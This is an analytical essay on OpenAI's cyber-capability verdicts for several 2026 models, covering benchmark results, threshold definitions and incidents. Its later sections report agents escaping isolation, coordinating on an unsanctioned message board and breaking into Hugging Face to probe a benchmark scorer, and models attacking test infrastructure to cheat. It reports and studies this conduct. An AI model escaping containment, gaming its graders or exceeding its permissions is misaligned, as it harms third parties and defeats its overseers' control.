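OpenAI did not report how many programs it tested, how many times it ran each model, or how much computing power it used. It also didn't say how many exploits would have prevented the July conclusion, or how many would have established that Sol was Critical. Presumably one confirmed exploit of critical severity would have prevented the conclusion.

Failures on only a few programs can't rule out a moderate success rate. The table assumes randomly chosen programs and one independent campaign per program. Its middle column gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate.

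| Programs tested, all without success | Highest success rate compatible with the result | Chance that a model able to exploit one program in five would fail them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% |

A model that could exploit one in five hardened programs would be extremely dangerous, because an attacker could choose among hundreds of programs. OpenAI would have missed such a model a third of the time if it tested five programs, but almost never if it tested twenty.

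OpenAI has good reason not to name programs with unpatched flaws, but publishing the number of programs would not help an attacker. In September it published the running times and setup for its tests of Astra without naming the products.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber provides some of the numbers that VulnLMP lacks. Its targets are off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws, and Irregular doesn't tell the model where to look. The model has to reach a fixed objective that the testers can verify. Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge and adjusts the estimate after seeing how models perform.

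| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Medium | 5 of 80 | 10 of 77 |
| Hard | 3 of 69 | 4 of 67 |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| All | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |

Sol did better than GPT-5.5 overall, but two equally capable models would differ by this much about 10% of the time if the results were independent. Irregular's description of Sol as slightly stronger seems about right.

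Zero successes in nine Elite challenges is compatible with a success rate of up to 28%. For GPT-5.5, the weaker model, which failed all 12 of its challenges, the limit is 22%. Its limit is lower only because Irregular ran more challenges with it.

Using the Elite failures to place Sol below Critical has a more serious problem. Astra later failed all seven Elite challenges that Irregular gave it, and OpenAI still rated it Critical. An inability argument works only if any model with the dangerous capability would pass the test. By OpenAI's judgment, a Critical model can fail all seven challenges, so failing them doesn't show that a model is below Critical.

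### Did Sol's discoveries meet the definition?

Each FrontierCyber success was a real compromise of a product in common use. Sol found a previously unknown flaw that let someone with a read-only account take control of a widely used database server. Irregular estimated that finding and exploiting it would take an experienced practitioner several days. Another flaw, in fully updated phones from a major manufacturer, let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. In a third case, Sol exploited a flaw within about five hours of the software's developers fixing it in the source code. The fix reached users four days later.

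OpenAI summarized what appear to be the first two flaws in milder terms. It mentioned changing and deleting data in the database, but not taking control of the server. It also mentioned reading other apps' data, but not altering it.

These finds fit much of the first condition for Critical, which requires working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against many hardened critical systems. The exploits worked, and the first two used zero-days. The phones had the latest security updates, and Irregular says FrontierCyber's targets keep their production defenses, so both were hardened in the ordinary sense. But Irregular also reported that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets, so it must have used a stricter standard.

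The best reason for placing Sol below Critical is that the definition requires exploits of "all severity levels". The attacker needed an account on the database or an app on the phone, whereas the most severe flaws let an attacker take over a system from outside. A model that can't produce exploits of that kind doesn't meet the first condition, however many less severe ones it finds. The word "many" is a weaker reason, because the definition doesn't specify whether the 19 challenges Sol solved are enough.

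Irregular supported the verdict by comparing Sol with GPT-5.5, which had also found the most severe of these flaws. Irregular concluded that finding them reflected an existing capability, not a new threshold reached by Sol. This shows that Sol was little more dangerous than GPT-5.5, but it doesn't show that either model was below Critical. If finding these flaws did meet the definition of Critical, GPT-5.5 had met it too, and OpenAI should have noticed in April.

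Under the principle Mowshowitz proposed in February, a model counts as High unless the developer knows it isn't. That is a demanding standard here. Unlike a developer with only saturated tests, OpenAI had evidence that Sol wasn't Critical. Whether that evidence was enough depends on the missing numbers. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners.

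### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

OpenAI also ran two public tests that start from known flaws, so the model only has to build the exploit. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and gives credit for 16 steps toward full control. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, including some based on flaws in V8 and the Linux kernel, and gives no credit for partial progress.

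A model that completed eight of the 16 steps for every flaw would score 50% under the first scoring method and zero under the second. The first method is better for seeing that a model is getting close to completing all the steps, while the second is better for determining whether it can do so.

In July, OpenAI treated both tests as informational and set no score that would count toward High or Critical. By September, it was using them to assess Astra against the Critical threshold. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reported ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for Sol and 100% for Astra. Penligent cautioned that exploiting a known flaw is different from discovering one, so even a perfect score doesn't mean a model can break into every real system.

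OpenAI had doubts about the perfect score too. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by using another published flaw from its training data. So the company built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days.

ExploitGym was further from saturation. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%. In November, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a security-focused version of Astra, scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber also built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, while Sol did so for 166 with the same software. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical even though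 it failed more than half of the ExploitGym challenges.

### The Astra decision

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, four weeks after publishing its verdict on Sol. It cited expert assessments and test results from the previous few days, but gave no scores.

OpenAI had no VulnLMP result to report for Astra in September because it had retired the test in favor of public benchmarks, new internal tests and assessments led by its own experts. Outsiders therefore cannot compare Astra with Sol on the test that decided the July verdict. But both models have results on several other tests, and Astra did much better on nearly all of them. SRE-Bench measures how well a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Sandbox Bench requires a model to exploit flaws in software components like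 those OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of those flaws were zero-days.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, September version | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite only | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Astra scored close to the maximum on SRE-Bench the first time OpenAI reported results for the benchmark, so a test can already be saturated when a developer first adopts it.

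Sol's result on FrontierCyber also rose, from about 10% of the challenges in July to 15% in September. The set of challenges had changed, which may fully explain the increase. If better testing software contributed, the July result understated what Sol could do.

The strongest evidence came from the expert-led assessments, in which Astra had to attack a browser and an operating system. It had web access and could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra produced a complete exploit for the official release of the browser after a total of 41 hours. It took less than 12 hours to gain full control of the operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

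The browser exploit alone would have prevented a conclusion like the one OpenAI reached about Sol. It is less clear whether this evidence shows that Astra could exploit "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI described only two such targets. OpenAI could also cite the zero-days that Irregular reported in browsers, phones and databases. Its summary of the threshold was also a little looser than the definition. OpenAI wrote that Astra could exploit many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", while the definition requires exploits of all severity levels "without human intervention".

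In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Irregular's browser challenge had one of the main protections switched off, but Astra got past that kind of protection in OpenAI's own test. The two organizations may have meant different things by "hardened", but their set-ups also differed. For example, Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. When one tester finds a limit and another doesn't, it is safer to assume that the model has the capability, so OpenAI was right to rate Astra Critical.

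This also makes the July verdict look less certain. OpenAI didn't report giving Sol the same expert-led test, which would have shown whether Sol's failure on VulnLMP depended on the setup. In August, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had used that model to find two linked flaws in V8.

### A test of the second condition

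OpenAI based its verdicts mostly on the first condition for Critical. The second condition, carrying out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, was tested more directly in December. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose security design had been reviewed. The institute did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model had to find one.

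GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault ended its twelfth attempt, and Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra probably has a true success rate above 78% on this network.

The result has limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Even so, Sol's failures are the best later evidence for the July verdict, because they come from an outside tester and concern the condition that VulnLMP didn't test.

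### Releasing a Critical model

Under its framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It had separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during an ExploitGym run. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

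On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, so the formal rating never stopped development by itself. Still, the company had spent nearly four weeks strengthening its controls because it could not rule Critical out. It encrypted Astra's saved versions, monitored all of the model's work with tools inside the company, and required the model to pass behavior tests before staff could use it.

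OpenAI restricted the public version of Astra. Under the standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% with access through Daybreak Blue, a program for approved defenders. When tested with attempts to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The case for release now depended on safeguards like these, because OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was incapable of serious attacks.

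Later releases followed the same pattern. OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber on 5 November and initially gave access only to selected customers. Both GPT-6.2 models, released later that month, were also Critical. OpenAI's card for them has a section on the tests for the Critical level, and Mowshowitz quotes its statement that the company had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

### How long the rule-out lasted

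Models could still fail tests on real software, and those failures were evidence that they were below the top level, which saturated tests could no longer provide. Success was also much less ambiguous. A model that passes a CTF challenge may still be unable to attack a real system, but a working exploit for an up-to-date browser is an example of the dangerous capability itself. In 2024, Righetti had asked for a test realistic enough that passing it would establish that a model is dangerous, and OpenAI's expert-led assessment of Astra comes close to that.

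OpenAI relied on tests on real software to rule out Critical for 15 weeks, from the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April to the conclusion about Astra on 6 August. The tests supported verdicts on two generations of models. OpenAI had anticipated the change in July, when it wrote that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but that this advantage for defenders might narrow as models improved.

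Further successes can't raise OpenAI's rating, because Critical is its highest level, but they can still show how quickly the danger is growing. Astra left 140 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges unsolved, so later models can still score higher. Because the targets are current products, Irregular can also replace them as manufacturers repair the flaws that models find. This makes scores from different months harder to compare, so Irregular would have to keep retesting older models, as it did with Sol in September.

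## What later discoveries and incidents showed about the verdicts

A below-threshold verdict is partly a prediction about what a model can do. Later events are a fair test of that prediction only if they involve the same model and the kind of ability the threshold describes. In many of the best-known cases from 2025 and 2026, the developer had not formally placed the model that caused the alarm below a threshold.

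| Event | Model | Cyber verdict at the time | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Anthropic's Claude | None, as Anthropic had no formal threshold | Chose targets and made key decisions |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Mainly an internal OpenAI research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller part | None published for the internal model; High, below Critical for Sol | Nobody directed the attack |
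| Linked flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, August 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High, below Critical | Used the model and confirmed its findings |
| Rise in criminal attacks, autumn 2026 | Various, including cheap open-weight models | Varied or none | Ran the attacks |

### GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August 2026, 32 days after it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company made the new model by training Sol further. OpenAI aimed to improve specialized skills, such as finding zero-days and linking exploits, and to make the model refuse fewer requests from approved security researchers.

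OpenAI's researchers used the model to study V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. They found two unknown flaws that an attacker could link to get past one of V8's layers of protection. To take over the computer, the attacker would still have had to escape the browser's outer sandbox. The researchers also used the model to find

- at least five flaws in a popular phone operating system, some of which a malicious app could combine to gain more control of the phone,
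- three critical flaws in a popular database, including a way for a remote attacker to run code, and
- more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges.

Sol's own results had been more modest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the model had found bugs and building blocks for exploits in tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. OpenAI nevertheless judged GPT-5.6-Cyber to be High, not Critical, because it had improved on some specialized tasks but not by enough. OpenAI gave no score or other finding that would have changed this verdict, and promised a system card later.

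The discoveries cover several kinds of widely used, well-protected software, so they come closer than Sol's to meeting the first condition for Critical. But that condition requires the model to develop working zero-day exploits, not just find flaws, and to do so without human intervention. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the V8 findings. Confirming them wouldn't count as help with the attack, but OpenAI didn't say whether the researchers also suggested where to look or what to try, so it's hard to tell whether the discoveries met the definition. In its later test of Astra, OpenAI explicitly barred its experts from offering ideas.

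It is also unclear how much the extra training contributed. Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench when both had the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. The Next Web concluded that the specialized model was better at a narrow offensive task but not at every related task.

The two models differed far more in how often they refused requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for Sol with its normal safeguards and 2% for Sol with the access given to approved defenders. Fewer refusals, more time, and help from researchers may therefore explain much of what the new model found. If so, Sol may already have had some of these abilities in July, and better elicitation might have revealed them.

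### Should a verdict cover further training?

Clymer and colleagues' version of the inability argument requires a model to fail even after fine-tuning. Whether Sol should have to meet that standard depends on whom OpenAI is worried about. Ordinary customers can't give Sol the training that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the released version's ability matters most for judging the risk from them. But someone who stole the model could train it that way, and so could OpenAI's own staff.

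OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, before any customer can use it. Theft and internal use are therefore among the main dangers that a Critical rating is supposed to address, so a "below Critical" verdict should cover capabilities that a modest amount of further training can bring out.

"Modest" training needs a limit, because enough training can make almost any model much stronger. A developer could set the limit at a share of the computing power used to train the original model, such as 1%, and then report what the model could do after that much training on hacking. OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it had used for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

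OpenAI assessed the new model separately before releasing it, which is better than applying Sol's verdict to it. The discoveries therefore don't show that the July verdict was wrong, but they make it look less certain, because OpenAI announced a version of Sol with much more impressive results only about a month later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability on ExploitGym, an exploit benchmark. Many copies of the models, working as agents on separate tasks, got out of the test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

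The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The agents separately gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

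At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

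OpenAI at first described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was probably to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They could already produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method.

The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They delegated much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long records to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". They studied how the models behaved and did not decide which capability threshold the models had reached.

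### Did the attack meet the definition of Critical?

The second condition for Critical concerns a model carrying out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The attack on Hugging Face was clearly end-to-end. Nobody had given the agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face, but they found a target, got in, spread through its systems and took data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that no human directed these actions.

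It is less obvious that the target was hardened. The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Experts told The Verge that the attack was fairly mundane, and one thought a competent human tester could have carried out every step. But the agents also had to find and use previously unknown flaws, and Hugging Face had a security team that eventually detected and stopped them. The agents also got past OpenAI's isolation measures, which OpenAI had tested before relying on them to contain these models.

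An attack can meet OpenAI's definition even if people could carry it out, so the experts' point about human testers doesn't settle the question. An attack can be novel if it combines familiar techniques in a new way. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that the incident showed models could find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems".

A stronger objection is that a large group of agents carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. OpenAI's definition refers to what "the model" can do, which could mean a single copy. But an attacker can also run many copies, and OpenAI later let Astra use copies of itself in the test that helped establish its Critical rating.

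An ability that ordinary tests missed can also appear in an incident because many more agents are trying. Suppose a single agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a system. A test with 12 independent attempts would detect this ability only about 1% of the time. If 1,200 agents tried independently, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time, and it could share what it found with the rest.

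On balance, the group of agents probably met the definition. At the very least, OpenAI could not have ruled it out on this evidence.

### Which model did it?

The attack doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about Sol. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of it. That model was similar in scale to Sol but trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit that other agents had developed and ran code on one Hugging Face server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get broader access. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data.

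Repeating someone else's exploit requires much less skill than devising one. Sol's part in the incident is therefore consistent with OpenAI's July finding that Sol could help with pieces of an attack but struggled to develop complete exploits.

OpenAI had published no verdict on the internal model. Its system cards accompany models it releases, and this one was for a small number of staff. The incident exposed a gap in that practice, since a model can do serious damage during testing even if the public will never use it.

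Several critics thought the incident should have triggered a Critical rating. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, agreed on "a plain reading" but noted that the wording left room for dispute. It was unclear, for example, whether the exploits were "of all severity levels". However, that phrase appears only in the first condition for Critical, and a model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack.

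OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It promised to review the incident with its Safety Advisory Group under the framework, but its summary of 26 August includes no verdict on the internal model. OpenAI still treated a new version of Sol as High in August, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and called it the first model designated at that level, so the company had not already given the internal model that rating.

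OpenAI treated the internal model much as it should treat a Critical one under its framework. It had locked the model away by 23 July and stopped all training and use of it on 25 July. Publishing a verdict as well would have shown outsiders how OpenAI interpreted words such as "hardened" and "novel" when applied to a real attack.

### What OpenAI knew before the July verdict

Some warning signs of the break-in came before OpenAI published its verdict on Sol on 9 July. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and getting unauthorized internet access. In late June, agents taking the same benchmark used an unknown flaw to gain control of an internal OpenAI service. Staff investigated after a security alert but decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests two days later.

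These agents' actions were evidence that models of about Sol's size could find and exploit new flaws in real systems, but they weren't direct evidence about Sol, because at least some of the agents were copies of the internal model. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders handling the July outage hadn't understood how significant the agents' communication was. It is unclear whether the people who reviewed Sol's capabilities knew about these events. A developer that looks only at test scores can miss what its models do outside assigned tasks.

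California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court could accept that claim about OpenAI's precautions without finding that any capability verdict was wrong. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response.

The investigation also showed that before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks the company used. If all 198 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 78%. GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5% in November would then be about 62% of the maximum, assuming that OpenAI still used a similar set of tasks. ExploitGym may be closer to saturation than it appears from the scores, and failure on an impossible task isn't evidence that a model lacks a capability.

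### Incidents in outside tests

OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents in August. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, models from two companies took 19 unsanctioned actions involving real accounts and services outside the simulated networks. Sol took two of these actions, one of which was a failed attempt to set up an attack. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but hadn't told them clearly how they could use it.

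In a separate test by Irregular, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet. An OpenAI model then broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. The model exploited a basic flaw rather than a zero-day.

Neither incident is good evidence against a verdict of "below Critical", because the website had a basic flaw and so was not a hardened target, and Sol's actions in the British test achieved little. The incidents mainly showed that testers could no longer rely on loosely controlled test environments, even for models below the highest threshold.

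### Attacks by people

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation. The group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, and Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details.

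The campaign is relevant to the reasoning behind OpenAI's verdicts. In the same month, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High largely because it considered even occasional mistakes incompatible with large-scale operations. Claude's mistakes inconvenienced the attackers but didn't prevent the campaign. The campaign can't confirm or refute a verdict on Claude itself, because Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold.

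People can make up for an unreliable model if it saves them enough work. If labor limits how many operations a group can run, and people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many. This fits the part of OpenAI's definition of High about removing bottlenecks. It is much further from Critical, because people were still making important decisions.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Many of the attackers used cheap open models or bought access to other models from illicit resellers. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

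The definition of Critical doesn't cover this kind of harm, which can happen without new strategies or attacks on hardened targets. The definition of High comes closer because it concerns scale, but a model that helps people try known techniques on thousands of poorly protected organizations might not meet either of that definition's two conditions.

OpenAI's framework also covers only severe harm, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A million attacks that each cost the victim $100,000 would add up to $100 billion, still short of that level. AI could therefore make cybercrime much worse without any model causing severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

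### Lenient verdicts or the wrong thresholds?

These events may mean that OpenAI was too lenient. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that if the Hugging Face attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. This criticism is persuasive for the internal model. It is weaker for Sol, which played a small part in the attack, and hard to assess for GPT-5.6-Cyber until OpenAI describes how much its researchers contributed.

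On the other reading, the verdicts were right as worded but the thresholds measured the wrong thing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, warned that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work, and said the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". It also predicted that small-scale misuse would probably appear, and be noticed, before large-scale misuse. The criminal attacks so far fit that prediction. The Critical threshold does not cover lowering the barriers for malicious actors, although OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists this as a cyber risk.

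The thresholds also measure what a model can do, but the break-in depended just as much on what the models were inclined to do and what OpenAI had done to contain them. In later tests, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. It also found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running during the July tests.

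A more capable model can be less likely to attack someone during a test. OpenAI built a test in which models could cheat by attacking nearby infrastructure. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's thresholds consider only ability, so they rate Astra as more dangerous. That is reasonable if the main concern is theft or misuse, but the ratings don't predict which model is more likely to attack during a test.

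OpenAI's response gives some support to this second reading. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. Sol is below Critical, the top threshold, so OpenAI had decided that some of its new protections were needed well before a model reached that level.

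Both readings can be true. OpenAI probably should have rated the internal model Critical, but that rating would have done little to stop cheap attacks on weakly protected companies.

A single event is weak evidence of how good a verdict was, because a careful verdict can still turn out to be wrong. Whether OpenAI judged Sol well in July depends on the evidence it had or should have looked for then. Known incidents are also a biased sample. Axios reported that Anthropic found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds may look more careless than one that does neither.

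A period without incidents is also weak evidence that a verdict was right. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has wrongly cleared a dangerous model, and a 10% chance that such a model would cause a publicly known incident within three months. If three months pass without such an incident, the chance that the verdict was wrong falls only to about 28%.
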